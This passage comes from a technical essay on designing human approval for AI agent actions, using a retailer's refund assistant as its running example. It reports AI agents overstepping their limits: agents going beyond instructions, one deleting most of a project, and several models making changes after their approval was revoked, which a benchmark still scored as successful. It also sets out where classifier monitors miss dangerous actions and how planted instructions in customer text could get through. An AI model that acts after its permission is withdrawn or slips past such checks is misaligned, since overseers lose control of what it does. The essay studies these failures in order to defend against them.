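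| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The log and the final screen contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the final screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues hadn't preregistered their analysis and call it exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

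The better screens took about twice as long to read as the short description, and the volunteers rated the work as much more demanding. Half of what they saw was unsafe, so they also knew to expect trouble. At the refund desk, a bad request might arrive once a week, and a supervisor with 200 detailed screens to review may well stop reading them.

### A call, a batch, a plan or a wider scope

The supervisor could approve refunds one at a time, which is precise but produces the most prompts. Approving a batch is quicker when many requests share a cause. If a faulty lamp leads to 30 refunds of £60, the supervisor can check the list, the total and any unusual refunds, then approve them together. One bad refund is easier to miss among 30, so the screen should list any that differ from the rest separately.

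Approving changes in batches works particularly well when the changes can wait. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them. The agent can't commit them itself. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them. An agent needs the user's approval to read sensitive files, because holding back changes can't reverse a leak.

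The retailer can't take back a refund once it is sent, but it could hold approved refunds for an hour first. A delay like this leaves time to cancel an otherwise irreversible action, though customers wait longer for their refunds.

An approver sees a plan before the agent has done much work, and people seem to engage with plans more than with single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented and only 3% of its permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a better one, so this doesn't show that people spot more dangers in plans. A plan also leaves details open, so after someone approves "refund the customer", the agent could still refund £18 or £180.

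Long tasks may need checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared ways of confirming an agent's work in a study with 48 people. Salerno and colleagues report that participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points instead of only at the end, because an early error can spoil everything after it. This finding is about preference and doesn't establish that intermediate checks prevent more harm.

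The riskiest option is to approve a wider scope, usually offered as "don't ask again". Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a script that replaces one word in one file. One option lets the user approve the script and stop future prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chooses it has seen one edit but approves many others. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allow practically any command. A supervisor who wants fewer prompts should instead set specific limits, such as refunds of up to £60 for the faulty lamp.

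### The answers, and no answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests letting the supervisor approve, reject or modify a request. If the supervisor changes £180 to £18, the new request has to go through validation again, because the supervisor may have mistyped the amount.

A refusal can also mean more than one thing. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for another way when something fails, which is useful if the supervisor objects only to the amount, but the retailer doesn't want that if the supervisor suspects fraud. The draft screen therefore has one button to refuse this refund and another to stop refunds on the order, and the harness enforces both.

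If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't run. Otherwise an attacker could get it through by waiting until the supervisor is away. This rule also delays honest customers, so the retailer should pass unanswered requests to a second supervisor.

### How carefully people read

An approval prompt offers no protection if the approver doesn't read it. People who see too many prompts may start approving them by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably understate carelessness.

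One interviewee stopped reading approval prompts under a three-hour deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns permissions from past approvals, since even repeated approvals may show only that the user was busy.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files, or had flaws that could allow this. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (some reports involved both). Even a short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be hard to judge, because approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

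The 290 reports don't measure how often approval works, since people rarely post about a disaster that an approval prompt prevented. They do show that fatigue can lead to worse mistakes than a careless click. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Anthropic's usage data shows that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

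The testers worked in a study environment, so they had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that manual review works badly. Still, even after a large correction for these problems, the testers would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

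### Rules that users write for themselves

People who tire of approval prompts could decide once and let software apply the decision. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions over a day, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Eleven were part of the task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

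One group approved every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model flagged. The third group wrote four rules before starting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
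| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules protected people least, mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. In this group, 148 actions that went beyond the task still ran. People had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered.

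It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more at the prompts. Those who chose "never" for an action didn't see its prompt, so the people who did see it may have been more permissive. That can't explain much of the difference for the lounge pass, because 31 of the 35 rule writers still saw that prompt and 61.3% of them approved it, compared with 32.4% of the people who were asked to approve every action. The rule writers may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

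After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules still differed significantly from per-action approval, but not from automated review. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and no participant could lose real money.

The automated review flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, but the people who answered the prompts approved almost half of them. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in this study.

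To enforce a plain-language rule, software must also identify which tools the rule covers. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to assign tools to categories. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The retailer avoids this problem by applying its £500 limit to one known function.

### Review by a second model

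Another way to reduce prompts is to let a second model judge most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account from March 2026, explains how Claude Code does this:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review them through version control, which records each change.
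3. Everything else goes to a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about whatever it flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. If no user is available, the run ends.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond its instructions. The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6% of those 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so the second look gives up some safety to avoid interruptions.

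In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Human supervisors can make this mistake too, but they can check with the person who made the request.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. This would work less well at the refund desk, where the clerk pastes the customer's message into the conversation. The classifier would receive the customer's text as part of the user's instructions and might treat a planted request as authorised. The harness would have to mark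 the pasted text as the customer's or leave it out. If it left the text out, the classifier couldn't detect that the retailer owes only £18.

In Anthropic's later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had seen. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, but allowed 6 that testers stopped. In a separate test by an outside company, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that test provides almost no evidence about how much the classifier contributed.

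Auto mode may do much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to run or deploy software. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them file edits that it allows without review. Miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% can all be accurate, because the tests ranged from plainly dangerous commands to requests whose authorisation was unclear. A developer would have to test auto mode on refunds to know how well it handles them.

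### More approval, or less to approve

Some people argue that a person should decide every consequential action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes the fullest case for keeping people involved. It argues that a request often leaves out what the user knows and cares about, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it, and that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that judges it. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 products it examined used approval while the agent was running, and it found none that relied on a model to infer the user's intent. That last finding is already out of date, because auto mode checks actions against the user's intent and Anthropic began making it the default in August.

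Others think frequent approval is unworkable and that tighter permissions should replace most of it. MeriTalk (2026) reports that US officials disagreed about this in October 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep someone involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring.

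The evidence favours tighter permissions wherever a rule can decide whether an action is allowed. People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's when every action needed their approval, and 75.8% of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' with the best screen. The tasks were too different to compare these rates directly, but an assistant without an export function can't export the customer records, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

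Some decisions need a person because they depend on facts that aren't recorded anywhere, such as a manager's promise over the phone. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode available. Yan's results are a reason not to assume that people will review approval prompts carefully if there are fewer of them.

For the refund desk, this supports still requiring supervisor approval for refunds above £50 and testing whether it works. The retailer could occasionally insert a fake request that should be refused, such as £180 for an £18 part, set up so that approving it pays nothing. If supervisors catch the fakes and almost never refuse a real refund below £80, the retailer can probably raise the threshold to £80. If they approve the fakes, a high approval rate on real refunds is not evidence that those refunds were correct.

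## Checking that an approval still covers the action

The supervisor has checked the warehouse record and approved £180 on order 4417. The approval is stored in a database, and the harness might not act on it for some time, especially if the retailer holds approved refunds for an hour. By then the approval is a remembered result of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Before the money moves, software must therefore confirm that the approval still stands and covers the pending refund.

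### The life of an approval

It helps to treat the approval as a small state machine, a record that is always in one of a few states and changes state only by fixed rules.

| From | To | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Granted | A supervisor with enough authority approves the request |
| Pending | Expired | Nobody answers in time |
| Pending | Replaced | Someone changes the request, for example from £180 to £18 |
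| Granted | Used | The payments service makes the refund |
| Granted | Expired | The time limit passes |
| Granted | Revoked | A supervisor withdraws the approval or stops refunds on the order |
| Granted | Replaced | A newer request for the same refund takes over |

A refusal ends the request without creating an approval. Once an approval has expired or been revoked, replaced or used, its state can't change. A supervisor who revokes an approval by mistake has to approve a new request, because the old approval could be based on facts that are hours old.

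The service that stores the approvals has to enforce these rules itself. The assistant's account still can't record decisions, though it may replace its own pending request. The service should check expiry against its own clock at the moment of payment. If it relies on a background job that marks old approvals as expired every ten minutes, an approval can still work for up to ten minutes after it expires.

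The change from granted to used needs the most care. The service must change the state and record the refund in a single step that no other call can interrupt. If it instead reads the state, pays, and only then writes "used", two identical refund calls that arrive together can both read "granted", and the customer receives £360 in total. If the service's reply gets lost and the call is repeated, the service will find the approval already used. It should then return the result of the first refund, which it can look up by the refund's unique reference.

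### A different action, or different facts

An approval can be granted and still not cover the refund. The refund may differ from the one the supervisor saw, perhaps because the harness sends the £180 to a different card. In that case the binding, which ties an approval to one exact action, has failed. Or the refund may be exactly what the supervisor approved, but the facts behind the decision have changed. Comparing the request with the approval reveals a different card but not changed facts, because the request and the approval still match when only the facts have changed.

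*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 public security notices about such failures in three agent products, whose developers have since fixed them. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. For instance, the code editor Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's computer, let a user approve a script by name and then ran the file even if its contents had changed. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common these failures are in other products.

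The facts behind the refund on order 4417 can change without any attacker:

1. At 14:00, the assistant requests £180. The customer has paid £240 and had nothing back, so the request passes validation.
2. At 14:05, the supervisor approves it.
3. At 14:07, a colleague who has the customer on the phone refunds £100. Only £140 remains.
4. At 14:10, the harness sends the approved £180 refund to the payments service.

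If the service pays, the customer gets £280 back on a £240 order. The service must therefore reject the approval, even though it is only five minutes old, came from someone with the authority to give it, and matches the order, amount and card in the request. The service shouldn't pay the remaining £140 instead, because nobody approved that sum and the colleague's £100 may already have covered part of the same complaint.

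### The gap between check and use

A time-of-check to time-of-use error occurs when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts on the old one. Agents are prone to this error because a model can take several seconds to choose its next action, and a person approving it takes longer.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo and judged 56 of them exposed, because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. Merging the reading call and the acting call into one tool worked better. It removed the model from between the two steps and cut the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

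A shorter gap leaves less time for a change but doesn't rule one out, and the same is true of a time limit on approvals. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, looked for a principled way to set such a limit. They used simulations of five systems that adjust themselves, including a network of connected devices and a job dispatcher, and followed approvals that were correct when the system received them. Eight steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of these approvals were wrong, depending on the system. They then estimated how long each approval would stay valid:

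validity ≈ distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

If a reading is 6 units inside its limit and has been moving by about 2 units a step, the approval lasts for 3 steps. Refusing approvals older than this reduced the failures to between 0% and 1.8%, although some of that reduction may come from blocking more actions.

The estimate suits quantities that change gradually, but refunds come in discrete amounts, and a single £100 refund puts the £180 request over the limit at once. The retailer should still let approvals expire so forgotten ones don't accumulate, but it also needs a check at the moment of payment.

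### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for that check, which he calls commit-time authorization. At the moment an action becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What it establishes | For £180 on order 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names this exact action | The supervisor's approval, still in the granted state |
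| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | No refunds so far, and no dispute with the bank |
| Dependencies | The steps that had to come first have finished | The warehouse has booked in the returned table |
| Binding | The request is the one that the approval covers | Same order, amount and card |
| Eligible path | The action may still run by this route | The case is open and still with the assistant |

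Let c be the exact action about to run, and let J be a justification with grant g, premises P, dependencies O, binding b and path e. Then

valid(J) = shape(J) ∧ trusted(J) ∧ coherent(J) ∧ live(g, c) ∧ current(P) ∧ ready(O) ∧ bound(b, c) ∧ eligible(e)

where ∧ means "and". The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. The other three concern the evidence. Shape requires every part that the policy asks for to be present exactly once. Trusted requires each claim to come from a service entitled to make it, so the warehouse can vouch for the table but not for the supervisor's approval. Coherent requires all the claims to belong to the same justification.

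If C is the set of justifications that accompany the action, the action may run only if

∃ J ∈ C : valid(J)

or in words, if at least one of them is valid. When two supervisors have separately approved the same refund and one withdraws, the other's approval can still support it.

Santos-Grueiro uses an example about a support ticket to show why coherence matters. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

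| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A careless program can make a change that no live approval covers if it checks the approval and the ticket version separately. It first checks whether a live approval exists and finds approval 3. It then checks whether it has a claim about the ticket's current version and finds the one that came with approval 4. Both facts are genuine and up to date, so the program makes the change. But approval 3 was for a version of the ticket that no longer exists, and the approval for version 8 is gone.

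The careless program checks only that each part is supplied by some justification, so it can accept a mix of parts from different justifications. Commit-time authorization adds a coherence condition, which requires a single justification to supply every part. To make this possible, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro built a case with mixed parts in LangChain, a framework for building agents. His software refused the change, but allowed it when he removed the coherence condition. He found no example among the 17 security notices, so the problem is so far known only from a constructed case.

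He also wrote a computer-checked proof that, in a formal model, every action that runs has a valid justification. The proof assumes that no action can bypass the check, that the services issue honest claims, and that the policy names every fact that matters. If the retailer forgets to include bank disputes in the premises, a disputed refund can still have a "valid" justification.

### Checking and paying in one step

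A justification can be valid when the software checks it and lose its grant a millisecond later. The service that makes the change therefore has to check and act in one indivisible operation, which programmers call atomic. Databases provide this through transactions and locks. If one database stores the approvals and the payments, the refund could work like this:

```
pay_refund(request, approval):

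    in one transaction:
        lock the payment record and the approval

        if approval.state != GRANTED:                     return REFUSE
        if now >= approval.expires:                       return REFUSE
        if request != approval.request:                   return REFUSE
        if payment.refunded != approval.refunded_before:  return REFUSE
        if payment is disputed:                           return REFUSE

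        record the refund as due
        approval.state = USED

    send the money, using the refund's unique reference
```

At 14:10, the payment record shows £100 refunded, but the approval was for an order with £0 refunded, so the fourth check fails. The transfer comes after the transaction because the bank isn't part of the retailer's database, and its unique reference makes the transfer safe to retry.

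The lock works only if every other program that makes refunds takes it too. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case, in which a program may delete a file only while no other job refers to it, and the references are in a separate table. In 100 trials, another program was adding a reference when the delete command ran. The command checked for references first but still deleted the file every time, because it couldn't see the unfinished addition. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, the deletion never went through. The lock raised the median time for an ordinary deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The retailer would need the same arrangement if it stored each refund as a separate row, since two simultaneous refund checks could each show £240 available.

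Santos-Grueiro compared several final checks on three small services, testing each check with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. Rereading the affected record in a separate step just before the action stopped only 3 of the unauthorised actions. It didn't detect forged evidence and missed every change made after the rereading. An atomic check of the full justification stopped all 12, and both methods allowed all the authorised actions. A service that made the whole check itself was just as safe without his software, CommitGate, which mainly saves developers from writing the same logic for each service.

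### When another service holds the approvals

If a separate service stores the approvals, the payments service can't lock them. It can check whether an approval is still valid, but the supervisor may revoke it between the check and the payment. When Santos-Grueiro timed a revocation to fall in that interval, software that had just rechecked both services still made the change in every run.

His solution is a single-use reservation, a short-lived token that carries the approval service's authority over to the payments service:

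1. The harness asks the approval service to let it pay £180 on order 4417.
2. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. This names the approval, the exact refund, the version of the payment record, the version of the policy, an expiry time and an identifier that no other reservation has.
3. The payments service compares the reservation with the request and with its own records. In the same transaction, it records the refund and stores the identifier.
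4. If anyone presents the reservation again, the payments service recognises the identifier and refuses.

The drawback is that the payments service will honour a reservation until it expires, even if the supervisor has since revoked the approval. If the reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the refund can happen up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, that is 1.01 seconds.

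A very short reservation would nearly eliminate this risk, but it would also block legitimate refunds. In tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, about 96% of 100-millisecond reservations were used before they expired when each request had its own client program. When all 16 shared one program, using a reservation typically took about a third of a second, so almost none succeeded. Longer reservations don't help when the requests compete for the same record. Only one request in each group of 16 went through, because it changed the record version that the other 15 reservations specified.

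The harness could use one approval to get several single-use reservations unless the approval service marks the approval as used when it issues the first. Santos-Grueiro leaves this decision to each application. At the refund desk, the cautious choice is to mark the approval as used immediately and have the supervisor approve again if the reservation expires before the refund goes through.

### What agents do when they lose approval

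These mechanisms would matter less if agents noticed when an approval no longer held. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks such as updating tickets. He told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions partway through each run. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change.

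| Model | No notice of the change | Notice from the service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |

(Anthropic's safety filters blocked the remaining Fable runs.)

In many runs without a notice, the agent had no way to discover the change. But even when its ordinary tools could have revealed the change, every model completed more than half of the tasks anyway. Notices nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. Notices can't solve it completely, because a supervisor may revoke an approval after the agent reads its last message.

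Ordinary measures of success can miss an agent acting after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

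He also tested agents on whole coding tasks in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each agent had to fix a bug in a Python library, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, someone revoked that permission. When the release service checked only that the target hadn't changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 of their runs. When it also checked the permission, it blocked every write whose permission had been revoked and allowed all 12 writes in comparison runs with a valid permission.

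The weaker service never checked the permission, so the contrast follows directly from the design. The more informative result is that the agents handled the refusal well. In 11 of the 12 runs, they published to a staging area they had separate permission to use, and in the remaining run the agent stopped. Their instructions had named staging as the alternative, so agents without an obvious fallback may do worse.

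CommitGate's initial check typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that applied the same policy to the same evidence. Both programs used reservations and an atomic write, so the difference doesn't show how much time protection would add to an unprotected service. The complete process took roughly 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the minutes a supervisor may take.

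Popular frameworks leave this check to the developer. The versions of LangChain and OpenHands that Santos-Grueiro examined run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the facts behind it. In 23 LangChain runs, the relevant facts changed while an approval was pending. LangChain then made 28 unauthorised changes, all of which failed in matching runs with his check in place.

### Binding an approval in a browser

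Checking that an approval still covers the action is harder when an agent works through a website, because the agent's developer usually can't change the service behind the site. Suppose the refund assistant had to fill in a form on a payment company's website. The page could change while the model was deciding what to do, and again while the supervisor was reading the request.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed after the agent had read them but before it acted. Some agents clicked on a subscription pop-up that had appeared over the intended link. Three avoided this mistake because they select a page element instead of a position on the screen. But all ten failed when prices or stock levels changed, because selecting the right "buy" button doesn't help if the price next to it has risen from $500 to $700.

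Jiang and colleagues' defence recorded every relevant change to the page while the model was processing, and cancelled the action if there were any. On the one agent they modified, it prevented the error in all ten runs of each of the 14 test cases. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, because browsers can't combine the two. The defence also stops the agent when an advertisement refreshes, and they didn't measure how often that would interrupt ordinary work.

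Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, check the outgoing request instead of the page, a method they call execution binding:

1. Before a payment or a similar action, trusted code in the browser reads the recipient and amount from the form itself, not from the button's label or the model's description.
2. The browser shows these values to the user in a window that the page can't alter.
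3. If the user approves, the browser stores the approved recipient and amount.
4. When the page submits the form, the browser reads the same values from the outgoing request and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If either value differs, the browser cancels the request and asks the user again.

A malicious page can show "Alice" as the payee until the user approves, then substitute another payee as it submits the form. A check before the click would miss the change, but execution binding can catch it by comparing the submitted request with the approval. In a test of this attack, the payment went through with no approval step and with an ordinary confirmation prompt, but execution binding stopped it.

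The attacks in the study succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the full system. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But a program played the user and refused every request that the system marked as high-risk, so the 0% assumes a user who always heeds the warning. The study also included only a few attacks that altered the action after approval, and Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of changing pages to later work.

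Execution binding covers only the values it compares. The browser identifies the recipient partly by the names of the form's fields, so it could miss a payee in a field with an unexpected name. Irshad and colleagues reduce amounts to digits before comparing them, and if that removes the decimal point, £18.00 and £1,800 would both become 1800. A retailer would do better to convert both amounts to pence. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't prevent the overpayment on order 4417, where the request matches the approval and the £100 refund is what changed.

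### Version numbers or facts

The payments service can detect changed facts with a version number that goes up whenever anyone edits a record. If the number has changed since the approval, the service refuses the refund. This is easy to build, and nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. But the service also refuses the refund after an irrelevant edit, such as a change to the customer's phone number.

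Zheng and colleagues measured this with 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. After the agent read a record but before it acted, they made either a harmful or a harmless change. For example, before an agent released a dataset for general use, the data might fail a quality check (harmful) or receive a note from an auditor (harmless). With no check at the moment of the write, 45.5% of actions were unsafe. The table compares three atomic checks.

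| The action goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe actions from listed hazards | Unlisted hazards stopped | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 0% | 3 of 5 | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 80% | 0% | 3 of 5 | 38.1% |
| The facts listed for this action still hold | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 | 74.4% |

The fact check completed almost twice as many tasks as the version check, but it could miss hazards that weren't on its list. In one case, an approval for a new role expired after the agent had read it, and the fact check still allowed the role to be granted because the expiry date wasn't listed. The version check detected that the record had changed. Both checks missed the two hazards that arose in other tables, such as a shared quota running out.

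The percentages depend on the mixture of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they could be very different in a real service. In a separate test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the version check blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless.

An agent's own changes can also cause a version check to fail. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each of the five models requested two changes to a ticket at once, and the approver allowed both. The first change raised the version number, so the service refused the second, although nobody else had changed the ticket.

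Version checks can also fail if the model supplies the version number. Some of the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested often wrote a different number from the one they had been shown. When the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, an unsafe action went through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three models. When the software kept the number it had recorded at the time of reading, no unsafe actions went through. The harness should therefore store the version number itself, for the same reason that it supplies the order number.

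Choosing the facts takes some thought. The obvious one for a refund is that enough money remains on the order, but a supervisor who approved £180 also saw that the customer had received nothing so far. These two conditions give different results:

| Change after the approval | Version of the order record | Enough money remains | No refund since the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer updates a phone number | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
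| A colleague refunds £50 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| A colleague refunds £100 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The warehouse finds that the parcel held a chair, not the table | Pay | Pay | Pay |

After the £50 refund, £190 remains, which is enough to cover the £180. But the £50 may have been for the same table, and the supervisor would probably want to know that. The facts on the supervisor's screen are a good starting point for the list, because the decision was based on them. They include the warehouse record, which none of the three checks listed in the table uses. For larger refunds, the retailer could add a version check that sends a changed order back to the supervisor with the difference highlighted, so that an unlisted change causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

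The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages after blocking an action that was no longer safe. When the message gave only the version change, the agent tried again 48.2% of the time if it saw an out-of-date copy of the record and 26.6% of the time if the copy was up to date. Adding that a required condition had failed cut the rate to 5.2%, and naming the condition cut it to 1.6%. Like Progent's explanations of blocked calls, a detailed message can help a manipulated agent as well as an honest one, but mentioning a colleague's refund on the same order reveals little. The system can tell the assistant that £100 went out at 14:07 and that the approval no longer holds. The assistant should then pass the case back to the clerk, who can ask the colleague what the £100 was for.

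## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

The checks on the £180 refund all examine a request that the model makes after reading the customer's message, so anything planted in the message may already have influenced the request. With privilege separation, one part of the program reads the message, and only a separate part, which never sees the message, can make payments.

### A login server in two parts

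OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server needs the system's highest privileges for a few jobs, such as checking passwords and proving the machine's identity with a private key. It also has to process whatever strangers send it. When one process did both, a bug in the network code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the work between two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. During login, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory instead of the file system. A small privileged process, the monitor, validates each of the child's requests before acting on it.

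The monitor accepts only a few requests, which depend on the stage of the login. At the start, the child can request only a signature and the numbers it needs to set up encryption. Next it can only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it can submit a password. If the child makes a request that isn't allowed at that stage, the monitor shuts down. The monitor supplies signatures but never the private key. It also determines whether a login has succeeded, so an attacker who controls the child can't simply claim that it has.

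After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges, and an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. Provos and colleagues found that the design would have limited the damage from several earlier OpenSSH flaws and from some that were still unknown when the team built it. The separation is now mandatory, according to OpenSSH's documentation.

OpenSSH's monitor is ordinary code, and it receives each request as a number with a few fields. In an agent, the privileged part often includes a language model, which may follow any text it receives as an instruction. The designer therefore has to control what the reading part sends back to the privileged part, as well as what the reading part can do.

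### Two models and a controller

The programmer Simon Willison made an early proposal for language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He described a privileged model that takes the user's requests and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes messages between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model never receives the text of the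 email or the summary.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and then pass it on.

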